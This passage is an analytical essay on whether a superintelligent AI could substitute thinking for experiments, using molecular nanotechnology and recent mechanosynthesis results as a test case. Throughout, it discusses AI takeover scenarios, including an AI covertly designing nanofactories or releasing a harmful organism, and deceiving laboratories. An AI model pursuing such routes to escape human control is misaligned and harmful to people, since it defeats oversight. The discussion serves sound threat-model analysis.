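Suppose a research project takes people nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in about three days, but it still waits a year, so the project goes only about ten times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only about three more days. To finish much sooner, the AI has to reduce the waiting. If it cut the wait to a tenth, the project would take about 40 days.

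Yudkowsky and Soares think it could, because a fast thinker can trade thought for tests in six ways:

1. It can find the answer in data that people have already collected, or use a simulation, as engineers sometimes do when they train robots.
2. It can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable.
3. It can run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results.
4. It can put several experiments into one and untangle the complicated data afterwards.
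5. It can build equipment that experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of candidate drugs after a single order to a laboratory.
6. It can design a device that works whichever of its best guesses is true, and skip the test.

Human researchers use all of these methods, but each works only under certain conditions. The third, repeating a quick test, helps when the errors are independent. If the test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority answer from 25 independent runs is right about 98% of the time. But if the test is wrong because the method is faulty, all 25 runs share the fault and repetition doesn't help. The sixth works only if one of the guesses is true.

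Commercial biology has already moved some way along the fifth route. A commenter under *Making Nanobots* quotes a 2018 talk by the biologist Dan Gibson about a machine that receives genetic code by email and turns it into DNA, proteins or viruses without human handling. Gibson said it did in a day or two what had once taken weeks or months. The machine shortens the wait for a sample, but someone still has to find out what the sample does.

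How much this helps depends on how many tests must run in sequence. An AI that needs fifty rounds of tests would finish in five months if each round took three days, but would need more than four years if each took a month, however many tests it ran in parallel within each round. The attack could still be quick, but years of laboratory work would give people far more opportunities to discover what the AI is doing.

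The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, as evidence that clever people find ways around delays. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that research can speed up enormously near the end, but much weaker evidence that anyone can skip the early work, because researchers spent many of the project's 13 years developing the methods that made the finish so fast.

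Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they spend much longer getting it right beforehand, and they fill it with general-purpose instruments that they can use for experiments nobody had thought of at launch. People do substitute thought for trials when trials are expensive. But a probe's makers can test its parts on the ground, often in conditions close to those in space, so although the launch is the first trial of the whole probe, it is seldom the first trial of its parts.

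### How much data can teach

Some of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from a mathematical point about evidence. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), a world full of Einsteins receives a few pictures from another universe, one bit at a time, and has decades to study them. Its scientists work out the other universe's physics from these pictures and eventually outwit the senders. The moral is that even Einstein extracted far less information than his data contained.

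There is a limit to what data can teach, and the story states it correctly: one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. To see why, suppose that a test can come out only yes or no. A share *p* of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, predicts yes, and the rest predict no. With probability *p* the answer is yes, and the researcher discards a share 1 − *p*. Otherwise the answer is no, and the researcher discards *p*. The average share discarded is

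*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest, at exactly one half, when *p* is one half. A lopsided test occasionally rules out almost everything, but usually it rules out very little.

Twenty ideal yes-or-no tests can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and thirty can single out one among about a billion. In principle, a researcher could run all twenty tests at the same time by numbering the possibilities in binary and having each test reveal one digit. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and researchers often need the result of one test to choose the next, so the tests have to run one after another.

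An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, so the amount of data is seldom the problem. *That Alien Message* also mentions that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and this limit matters more here. A library of a billion photographs may contain no information about how strongly two unfamiliar molecules stick together.

The best-known sentence in the story claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would not necessarily be the leading hypothesis, but the AI would be considering it. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, answered this at length. Three frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that, more frames of the same scene add less and less. They can't show that masses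 attract each other, because the pull between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish measured such a force between metal balls in the 1790s, but he needed a purpose-built apparatus with a very heavy ball and a cage to keep out draughts. (The apple and the grass in titotal's own pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.)

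titotal seems right that observations have to suit the question. The example says less about takeovers than its fame suggests, however, and titotal admits that no real AI would be so short of information. An AI with access to the internet could simply look up general relativity.

Evidence can also turn up in unexpected places. In the discussion under *Making Nanobots*, one critic compares the essay's argument to someone in the 1500s saying that nobody will ever know what the Sun is made of, because nobody can go there and take a sample. Scientists later found out from sunlight, so the comparison is a good warning against saying that something can't be known. But they could use sunlight this way only after new experiments, in which chemists heated known elements in laboratories and recorded the colours each one gives off.

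### What general relativity shows

Yudkowsky and Soares also use general relativity as a case where the wait for a test didn't matter. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity had bent their light as the theory predicted. The supplement says this confirmation took eight years. But careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect against bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner could do without that protection.

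Einstein completed the theory in 1915, only four years before it was tested. The gap is eight years if one counts from 1911, when he first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight. His answer then was about half the correct one, and observations of an eclipse that year would have shown the error. He found it by developing the theory further, before anyone had made such observations. The episode therefore supports both sides a little, since even a great physicist's early prediction was wrong, but more thinking corrected it.

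Mercury's orbit could support general relativity only because astronomers had tracked the planet precisely for generations. Old data can settle a new question if it happens to include the right measurements. *Making Nanobots* argues that nobody has collected the right data for new kinds of molecular machine. In a reply under the essay, its author compares the problem to high-energy physics, where researchers need an accelerator because random measurements of other things contain no information about the answer.

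The supplement's last example from relativity is the GPS satellites. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, their builders included one clock setting that used Einstein's correction and one that didn't, so the system would work whether or not Einstein was right. But the engineers had only two possibilities to cover, while the designer of a self-assembling factory might have uncertain choices at thousands of points.

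Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that present-day language models lack the means to make a leap like Einstein's, though models that simulate the physical world might supply it. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy reasons that Einstein had too little data for induction and could not have deduced his starting assumptions, so he must have reached them by abduction. This helps Yudkowsky in one way, since Zahavy agrees that a great discovery can need very little data.

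*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could rediscover general relativity. Several teams have tried this kind of experiment. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of puzzling physical effects known at the time. One of its answers was that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. Another team's model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because misdated documents had slipped into its training data.

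In a third test, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The models in these tests are much narrower than the strongest current AI, so their failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. 张 also reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that Mullainathan considers the result a real conceptual advance. But thought can replace experiment more completely in mathematics than in any other field, because a proof can be checked without building anything.

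### Simulating instead of testing

Physicists already know the laws that a tiny machine would obey, so an AI might simulate its experiments on a computer. The difficulty is the amount of computation this would take.

In quantum physics, electrons influence one another so closely that an exact description must include a number for every possible arrangement of all of them together. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, there are 1,000 positions. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, two take a million, and *N* electrons take 1,000 to the power *N*. A water molecule has ten electrons, so describing it takes 10³⁰ numbers, and describing five water molecules together takes 10¹⁵⁰. Many of these numbers repeat because electrons are identical, but even without the repeats, the description of five water molecules has more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.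 A small protein has thousands of electrons, so describing it exactly would take far more.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of all their joint arrangements. Its cost grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and some more accurate methods grow with the fourth power or faster. Suppose each kind of calculation takes one minute for 100 electrons:

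| Electrons | Cost grows as the cube | Cost grows as the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 190 years |

With the less demanding method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten times as many electrons in the same time. Each calculation also covers only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow the atoms as they move, a simulation usually advances about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so one second of real motion takes around 10¹⁵ steps.

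This rules out exact simulation of a molecular factory on any ordinary computer, but the AI may not need to be exact. In the comments on *Contra EY*, someone who simulates materials for a living agrees that exact calculations are impossibly slow but says approximations work quite well for many purposes. Another commenter points out that the discouraging results about how much computing is needed concern the hardest cases. A designer can choose easier ones, and can prefer molecules whose predicted behaviour hardly changes when the calculation is slightly wrong.

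Someone in the nanobots discussion suggests that an AI could check its approximations without a laboratory by comparing the results of a fast method with those of a slower one on small systems, or with the vast amount of published chemistry. It would need the slower calculations only for its basic building blocks. Once it understood those, it could treat them as simple units, as a circuit designer uses a transistor without recalculating how electrons move inside it.

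One sceptical commenter notes that chemists still search for room-temperature superconductors and better catalysts for making fertiliser largely by trying candidates, because nobody can calculate the answer reliably. Another says that electrical engineers use fast, rough simulations from day to day but run a slow, detailed one before ordering a circuit board. In one case, an AI tool cut a three-hour calculation to three seconds with 94% accuracy. That helps a lot with design, but an engineer would still run the slow version before paying for production, and the finished board can still malfunction.

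It's unclear whether the molecules that are easy to predict include enough kinds to build a working factory, and nobody has a list of them. Better approximations will reduce the number of experiments needed, and *Making Nanobots* says quantum computers might reduce it much further, though this is unlikely. An approximation that has worked for thousands of familiar molecules may still fail for a new kind, and the usual way to find out is to make one and measure it.

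### Safety margins

Engineers often succeed without knowing exactly how their materials behave. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise molecular nanotechnology, makes this point in a passage from *Radical Abundance* quoted by a commenter under *Making Nanobots*. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. Then they add a safety margin. Aircraft wings hold because their designers allow for flaws, cracks that grow with use, and errors in their own calculations.

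Drexler also notes that scientists look for the unknown while engineers avoid it. An engineer can put a device in a sealed box to keep out dirt and weather, which leaves far fewer things to predict. An AI should be able to use the same strategy. One of Sokolsky's critics suggests that if the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5% for complicated reasons, the machine can simply apply 10% more than the usual amount.

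This is probably the best argument against demanding perfect prediction. But a safety margin protects only against errors whose size the designer can roughly guess. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight because their designers had underestimated how quickly the metal around openings in the cabin would fatigue. A molecular machine also may not have room for a generous margin in every direction, because too much force can break the wrong bond.

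*Making Nanobots* agrees that engineers do what Drexler describes, but says that finding a reliable design in the first place took a great deal of experiment, as it did with the transistor. Drexler's own example supports this, because the table of steel strengths was made by breaking many samples of steel. Once such tables exist for molecular parts, an AI might be able to design a whole machine with few further tests, but laboratory work on placing atoms mechanically has hardly begun to supply them.

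An AI could avoid much of this by borrowing from biology, since living cells already copy themselves and their parts are known to work. The essay accepts that this solves the copying problem, but the AI would also have to control the cells. They would need to communicate with one another, run fairly complex software, and connect back to the AI over the internet. The essay calls this a monumental task that would need a lot of its own research. This objection is strong against a plan to replace human workers with modified organisms, but much weaker against a plan that only requires an organism to spread and do harm, because that organism would need no instructions after its release.

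### The argument over AlphaFold

Yudkowsky thinks the nanobots essay's reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold 2. He recalls in the discussion that people told him in 2008 that a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. They had respectable reasons, since many weak forces act on a folding protein at once and nearly cancel out, and the final shape may depend on unstable intermediate stages.

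Yudkowsky expects the reply that designing new molecular machinery is different. He says a consistent sceptic in 2008 would have had to predict that fairly simple AI could work out how natural proteins fold by finding patterns in a database, but that even a superintelligence could not pick out a few proteins that fold predictably. He calls that "a very strange prediction" and doubts that anyone would have made it. He has a point, because people who set limits on what AI could work out from existing data have often had to revise them.

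Critics answer that AlphaFold 2 relied on experiments people had already done. It learned from a database of roughly 170,000 protein structures, the product of about half a century of laboratory work. *Making Nanobots* points out that the task was also easier because natural proteins are built from the same small set of amino acids.

The critics' other reply is that AlphaFold 2 left problems unsolved. A commenter notes that it still made mistakes, particularly in long, loose stretches of a protein. Sokolsky adds that it gave one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change shape with their surroundings, and that it left out metals and other small molecules that many proteins need. Later versions have filled some of these gaps, so a sceptic shouldn't rely on any one of them. A more lasting difficulty is that what a protein does can't be fully worked out from its shape,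 and a factory depends on what its parts do to each other.

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein folds from examples, without calculating the physics of every step, which people had supposed was necessary. Amodei considers it an early proof that AI can succeed where decades of careful physical modelling had not. The method depends on having examples, so its success is most encouraging for plans that stay close to natural biology and least encouraging for plans that require machines unlike anything in nature.

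### Skills that need practice

The same shortage of examples may affect much more than chemistry. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. If AI companies fully automate their own research, that will produce better AI researchers, but it won't quickly lead to an AI that is superhuman at everything, because nobody has recorded the practice material for most tasks. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre might only be getting better at tests. This would be an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

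Reed distinguishes between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. The internet has both for programming, because the code is the work, but only commentary for most other activities. Training an AI to be a politician using books about politics would be like training a chess program on articles about chess instead of on games. Reed argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples.

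Simulated practice has a related weakness, because someone has to know whether the simulation is right. On SWE-Bench, a test in which AI repairs real software, Reed reports that the people who maintain the programs would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that what millions of people want becomes known only through their choices. A simulator therefore has nothing to copy until they have chosen.

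However, an AI might develop such a good general method of learning that it could pick up any skill within moments of leaving the data centre. Reed doubts this, because researchers can't tell which learning method is best without trying them on a wide range of real problems. Reed's view is an informed guess. People sometimes handle situations they have never practised, by reasoning from similar ones, and nobody knows how far a superintelligence could extend that ability.

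If Reed is right, a secluded AI looks unlikely to take over in its first weeks, because it would have had little practice at deceiving laboratories, running secret organisations or anticipating governments. But he expects AI companies to give their systems the missing experience by putting them to work throughout the economy. An AI that had spent years managing factories and running experiments for paying customers would have openly gained much of the practice that the secluded AI lacked.

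### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this dispute consists of general claims about intelligence, although the answer surely differs between a new virus and a molecular factory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a more specific approach. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, observes that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become and very little about how difficult particular inventions are. Its proposal has three steps:

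1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AIs are like, including how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Varying the assumptions then shows how much the answer depends on them. If AIs that work a hundred times faster than people would finish only twice as soon, experiments or construction must be taking most of the time. Epoch AI knows of only one public study of this kind. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

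Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting that people start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, people who believe the takeover stories would have to say which further ability would make it possible. Failing to find a route would not prove that none exists, but it would give the two sides something specific to argue about.

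Epoch AI also defends the idea that people can reason usefully about machines that don't exist yet. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse. Both men also relied on laws of motion that physicists had tested for centuries. They correctly worked out what was possible, but engineers needed decades of building to make it work, and many rockets exploded along the way.

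## Molecular nanotechnology as the test case

In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, the AI's decisive invention is a tiny factory that builds with single molecules. This is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of machines to put molecules or atoms exactly where a designer wants them. It is a good test of how far thinking can replace experiments, because theorists have designed such machines since the 1980s and simulated some of the chemistry they would need, and experimenters have since tried to carry out that chemistry.

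### What *Nanosystems* calculated

Most later arguments rest on K. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about what people could build if they controlled every atom. Drexler chose machines he could analyse rather than the best possible ones, and made cautious assumptions about them. His computers, for example, use sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 the motion of a rod was easier to calculate than the behaviour of a very small electrical circuit. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives the example of a gear with about 3,500 atoms, compared with about 10,000 in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

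Drexler proposed making such parts by mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically pushing reactive molecules into position. The supplement compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks so that some join up. With mechanosynthesis, a machine would place each brick where it belongs.

Heat keeps all atoms moving, so a tool might miss its target. The tip of a tool wanders around its intended position by a typical distance σ, where

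σ² = *kT* / *s*.

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *s* is the stiffness of the tool. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). If the tool hits the wrong site whenever it strays more than 0.125 nanometres, roughly half the spacing of the atoms on a diamond surface, it would miss less than once in a billion attempts. A tool one-tenth as stiff would miss about once in twenty. This is one reason to build with diamond and similarly stiff materials, which nanotechnologists call "diamondoid", rather than softer ones such as protein.

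The machines in *Nanosystems* could copy themselves in about an hour. At that rate, one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram would become more than a tonne of machines in sixty hours, given enough energy and materials. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in building the first one, and the book only sketches how people might do that.

Later work left the same gap. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix worked out how a factory could move its parts, power itself and keep cool. He thought existing engineering could handle everything except the mechanical chemistry needed to make the parts. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Jacob, another enthusiast, found that Drexler's mathematics mostly works, although the machines might be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. But researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments.

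A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2006. It said nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing, because it had found no experimental results to base a prediction on, and it recommended experiments.

### Cells as an existence proof

Physics allows tiny factories that copy themselves, because living cells already do this. A single-celled alga is a few thousandths of a millimetre across, runs on sunlight and can usually copy itself within a day. Inside it, ribosomes assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, and another molecular machine, ATP synthase, has a rotor that turns as charged particles flow through it, much like a water wheel.

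Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology sets only a lower bound on what molecular machines can do. Natural selection can keep a change only if it helps right away. If an improvement needs five genes at once, and one in ten members of a species carries each gene, only one in 100,000 will have all five (0.1⁵), far too few for the improvement to spread. A human engineer can make five changes together. Evolution also favours soft materials, because small mutations can more easily make useful changes to a loosely held structure. The forces that hold a protein in its folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have beaten nature in other areas. For example, the largest aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as any bird can.

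Living cells show that self-copying factories can work in water with soft parts, which is less than the takeover scenario requires. They don't show that a factory made of diamond can work, and they provide almost no evidence about how hard it is to build the first self-copying factory, because every living cell comes from an earlier cell. The first cell emerged only after hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of failures.

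The supplement's example of a successful prediction shows the same gap between showing that something is possible and building it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman noted that DNA stores a bit in about fifty atoms. He allowed a hundred atoms per bit and calculated that every book ever written would fit in a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. A modern two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh as much in a storage element about 0.6 millimetres wide, so it is about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's cube. After more than sixty years and vast investment, engineers are still well short of the storage density that bacteria achieve.

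### From proteins to stronger materials

An AI that wanted diamond machines would have to start with something that laboratories can already make, and the usual proposal is protein. In outline, the route has three stages:

1. Ribosomes make proteins from genetic instructions.
2. Some of those proteins help to make materials that aren't protein, as they do when a body grows bone or a tree grows wood.
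3. Specially designed proteins make small, stiff tools, and these make stiffer and more precise ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce, directly or indirectly, a tiny arm that moves individual atoms. They argue that evolution would not have produced such an arm even if it were easy to build, because an incomplete arm is useless.

The first two stages happen in every forest. The third is a conjecture, and the supplement doesn't explain how it would work. One difficulty is that proteins normally work in water, but the tools chemists have designed for mechanosynthesis have bare, highly reactive ends that would attack water. Laboratories use these tools in a near-perfect vacuum at very low temperatures. The AI would have to move from water to vacuum at some point, or find a less reactive chemistry that works in both.

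titotal, the computational physicist who answered the webcam claim, raised a related doubt in a 2023 investigation of the whole idea. Researchers can already hold a tool with a precise, computer-controlled arm, so it isn't obvious what they would gain by giving it to a wobbly biological machine. The best answer is probably numbers. A microscope arm does one job at a time, whereas a flask can hold trillions of proteins.

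titotal was more hopeful about machines that stay close to biology. Researchers can fold strands of DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it down elsewhere when the acidity of the surrounding liquid changes. These devices show that people can design moving molecular machines, but they are as soft as the biology they imitate and can't yet build copies of themselves.

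A workshop described in Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) considered an intermediate route, a molecular printer that would position ready-made blocks instead of single atoms. If each block had a hundred atoms, a part the size of the gear described above would need 35 placements instead of thousands. Chemists would have to make the blocks first, but they are good at that.

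### An artificial red blood cell

In 1998 Robert Freitas, a researcher who writes about medical nanotechnology, published a design for an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire-like crystal that carries oxygen under pressure and is a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that the shell could withstand about 100,000 atmospheres, but his design used only 1,000, leaving a hundredfold safety margin. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural ones, and a person who had them could hold their breath for about four hours.

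Beyond the shell, Freitas planned for his cell to take sugar from the blood for energy and carry sensors and a simple computer, and he checked whether it would settle out of the blood too quickly. The design gives good reason to think that red blood cells are far from the physical limit.

However, nobody can make one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a flawless one-kilogram diamond ball, which is easy to describe but very hard to make. The shell's strength follows from the known strength of crystals, and a safety margin of a hundred covers a lot of uncertainty about it, but a margin in the design doesn't help anyone put billions of atoms in place.

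Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a first idea for something so new and complex is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". They mean this as a defence of the general idea, since other designs might succeed where Freitas's failed. But the concession is a problem for a one-shot plan, because the AI's first factory would also be a new and complex design. The AI would have to be good enough to avoid such issues on its first attempt, or find them in private before it acts.

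### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Scientists disputed whether mechanosynthesis could work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a tool's "fat fingers" would leave no room to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that its "sticky fingers" would not let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his machines would carry a reactive group of atoms on the end of a rigid tool instead of using fingers, and that the tool's shape and the strength of the bonds would determine where the group ended up.

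Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist better known for his work on cryptography, set out to settle the matter by building a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough to sit on a desk that would build diamondoid products atom by atom. They began working together in 2000, and by 2010 their group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had grown to 25 participants in four countries. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four new abilities this needed: building diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines at once, and designing the machines. On the timetable that titotal found, the group expected working prototypes, programmable assembly and large-scale parallel assembly by 2023, and nanofactories on sale by 2030.

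Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. By 2007 they had analysed 65 sequences of reactions and nine tools, which together could in principle build diamond and copies of the tools. titotal read this work, found no obvious faults in the methods, and described one calculation in detail.

The task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't just let go of the atoms, as a bricklayer lets go of a brick, because they have to be chemically bonded to it. titotal compares the job to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the other side of the brick to a wall, and then tearing your hand away. The brick stays on the wall only if the glue on your hand gives way first.

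The researchers therefore designed a cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at the corners that held the carbon pair, because carbon's bonds to germanium are fairly weak. They calculated that attaching the pair to the diamond would release about 3 electronvolts (breaking a strong chemical bond takes about 5), so that step would happen readily. Pulling the tool free afterwards would take about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply, but tearing the carbon pair back off the diamond would take less. When the researchers simulated the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four trials out of five. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. The calculations also suggested that two tools would fuse if their tips met, or would pull hydrogen off each other.

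A more elaborate simulation, which appeared in February 2006 and took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, gave a much better result. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports that the germanium tool placed the carbon pair both at room temperature and at about −193 °C. titotal thought it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admitted not knowing enough about simulations of mechanical force to judge. It could happen, because when a tool is pulled hard, the first bond to break isn't necessarily the one whose breaking would leave the atoms with the least energy.

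One simulation found that a tool would let go of two carbon atoms one time in five, while another found that it would do so every time. A further calculation could show which simulation was right only if people already trusted its method, so they needed to test the tool in an experiment.

### Ten months with diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was the only experimenter in the collaboration. He had joined after criticising the group's proposals in a 2004 debate, and he thought the experiments were worth doing even though he doubted they would succeed. His project started in 2008. He told titotal that after ten months of work, his team had only a few poor images of the diamond surface and had not yet tried to place a carbon atom.

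Moriarty's team had trouble imaging diamond with an atomic force microscope, and researchers who can't see a surface can't tell whether they have put anything on it. The microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip, and the quality of its images depends on the last few atoms of that tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip with a pulse of voltage or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back, which was slow and often frustrating. A good diamond surface also takes a lot of work to prepare, while a good silicon surface can be made easily by heating it to about 1,200 °C and letting it cool.

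Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after about a year and switched to silicon, where they made an atomic switch that they could flip by pushing it with the tip. The theorists had spent years on whether the carbon would leave the tool, but a practical problem missing from their calculations stopped the diamond work. titotal concludes that an AI that planned everything in advance might be stopped the same way, which is the lesson critics of one-shot plans find most persuasive.

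The episode is good evidence that theory leaves things out, though the problem may have been foreseeable. In 2004 Moriarty had already called the proposed reaction "practically near-impossible" and asked how anyone would find one tool with another. He knew from his own work how often a molecule sticks to the tip and ruins an experiment. An AI that knew everything microscopists know might have chosen silicon from the start. But much of this knowledge comes from laboratory work and is never published, partly because researchers seldom write up failed experiments.

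When another critic, the physicist Richard Jones, listed obstacles to Freitas and Merkle's plans in 2008, they replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that these were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They turned out to be right about the most basic step, but researchers achieved it only 18 years later, on a different surface.

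### What laboratories have done since

titotal concluded in 2023 that this line of research was "fairly dead", because almost nobody had published on it for a decade. In fact it had moved into a company. Damian Allis, a chemist who worked with Freitas and Merkle, tells the story in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. He joined them at Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. In 2017 the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the business, which became CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. As Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains, the group's academic papers stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. The company published its first experimental paper in August 2025, and its main results followed over the next year.

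The company got around the problem of unreliable tips by reversing the usual arrangement. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The company instead moves a flat piece of silicon, on which it builds, over a surface dotted with tall, three-legged molecules. Each molecule does the job of the tip, and because they all have the same design, the researchers know exactly which atoms are at the end.

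Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they use it to place a pair of carbon atoms:

1. They cover the building site with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then remove two hydrogen atoms where they want the carbon.
2. They choose a molecule that is standing upright and, with a pulse of voltage, remove the iodine atom that protects its carbon pair.
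3. They line the molecule up with the bare spot and turn the voltage off.
4. They bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, and take an image after each step until something changes.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and the carbon stayed in position for days or weeks. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place. The hardest step, completing a second chain right beside the first, worked in 27 of 32 attempts. A tool can evidently release the atoms it places, contrary to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection.

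The results also show how well theory predicts such reactions. As the tool pulls away, the carbon stays on the silicon if its bond to germanium breaks, or on the tool if its bond to silicon breaks. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, so the carbon should, if anything, have stayed on the tool. In the laboratory, it nearly always went to the silicon. The team's detailed simulation of the whole movement agreed with the experiment, but the two bond strengths were too close to predict the outcome on their own.

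The same tool was much less dependable on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. So they redesigned the tool only to remove silicon. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond to 5.488 electronvolts, and shortened its legs. As they expected, the new tool kept its carbon and removed silicon in all 63 attempts at −269 °C and all 100 at −196 °C.

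That success supports the optimists, because the researchers correctly predicted what a new molecule would do. The size of the energy difference seems to have mattered, since the calculations could not predict the outcome when the competing bonds differed by a few hundredths of an electronvolt but did so correctly when the difference was about 0.3. An AI could use the same approach and choose only reactions with a large difference. Still, Blue and colleagues already knew from hundreds of experiments which two outcomes were competing, and a designer who had never seen the first tool fail might not have known what to fix.

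The table compares these results with the steps that a nanofactory needs.

| Step | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 attempts |
| Remove a chosen silicon atom | 163 of 163 attempts with the redesigned tool |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms on a chosen site | 184 of 197 attempts, on silicon |
| Join carbon to carbon already in place | Chains of four atoms |
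| Correct a mistake | A few cases, such as removing a stray silicon atom |
| Reload a used tool | Still to come |
| Build a solid three-dimensional part | Still to come |
| Run many tools at once | Still to come |
| Build a factory that copies itself | Still to come |

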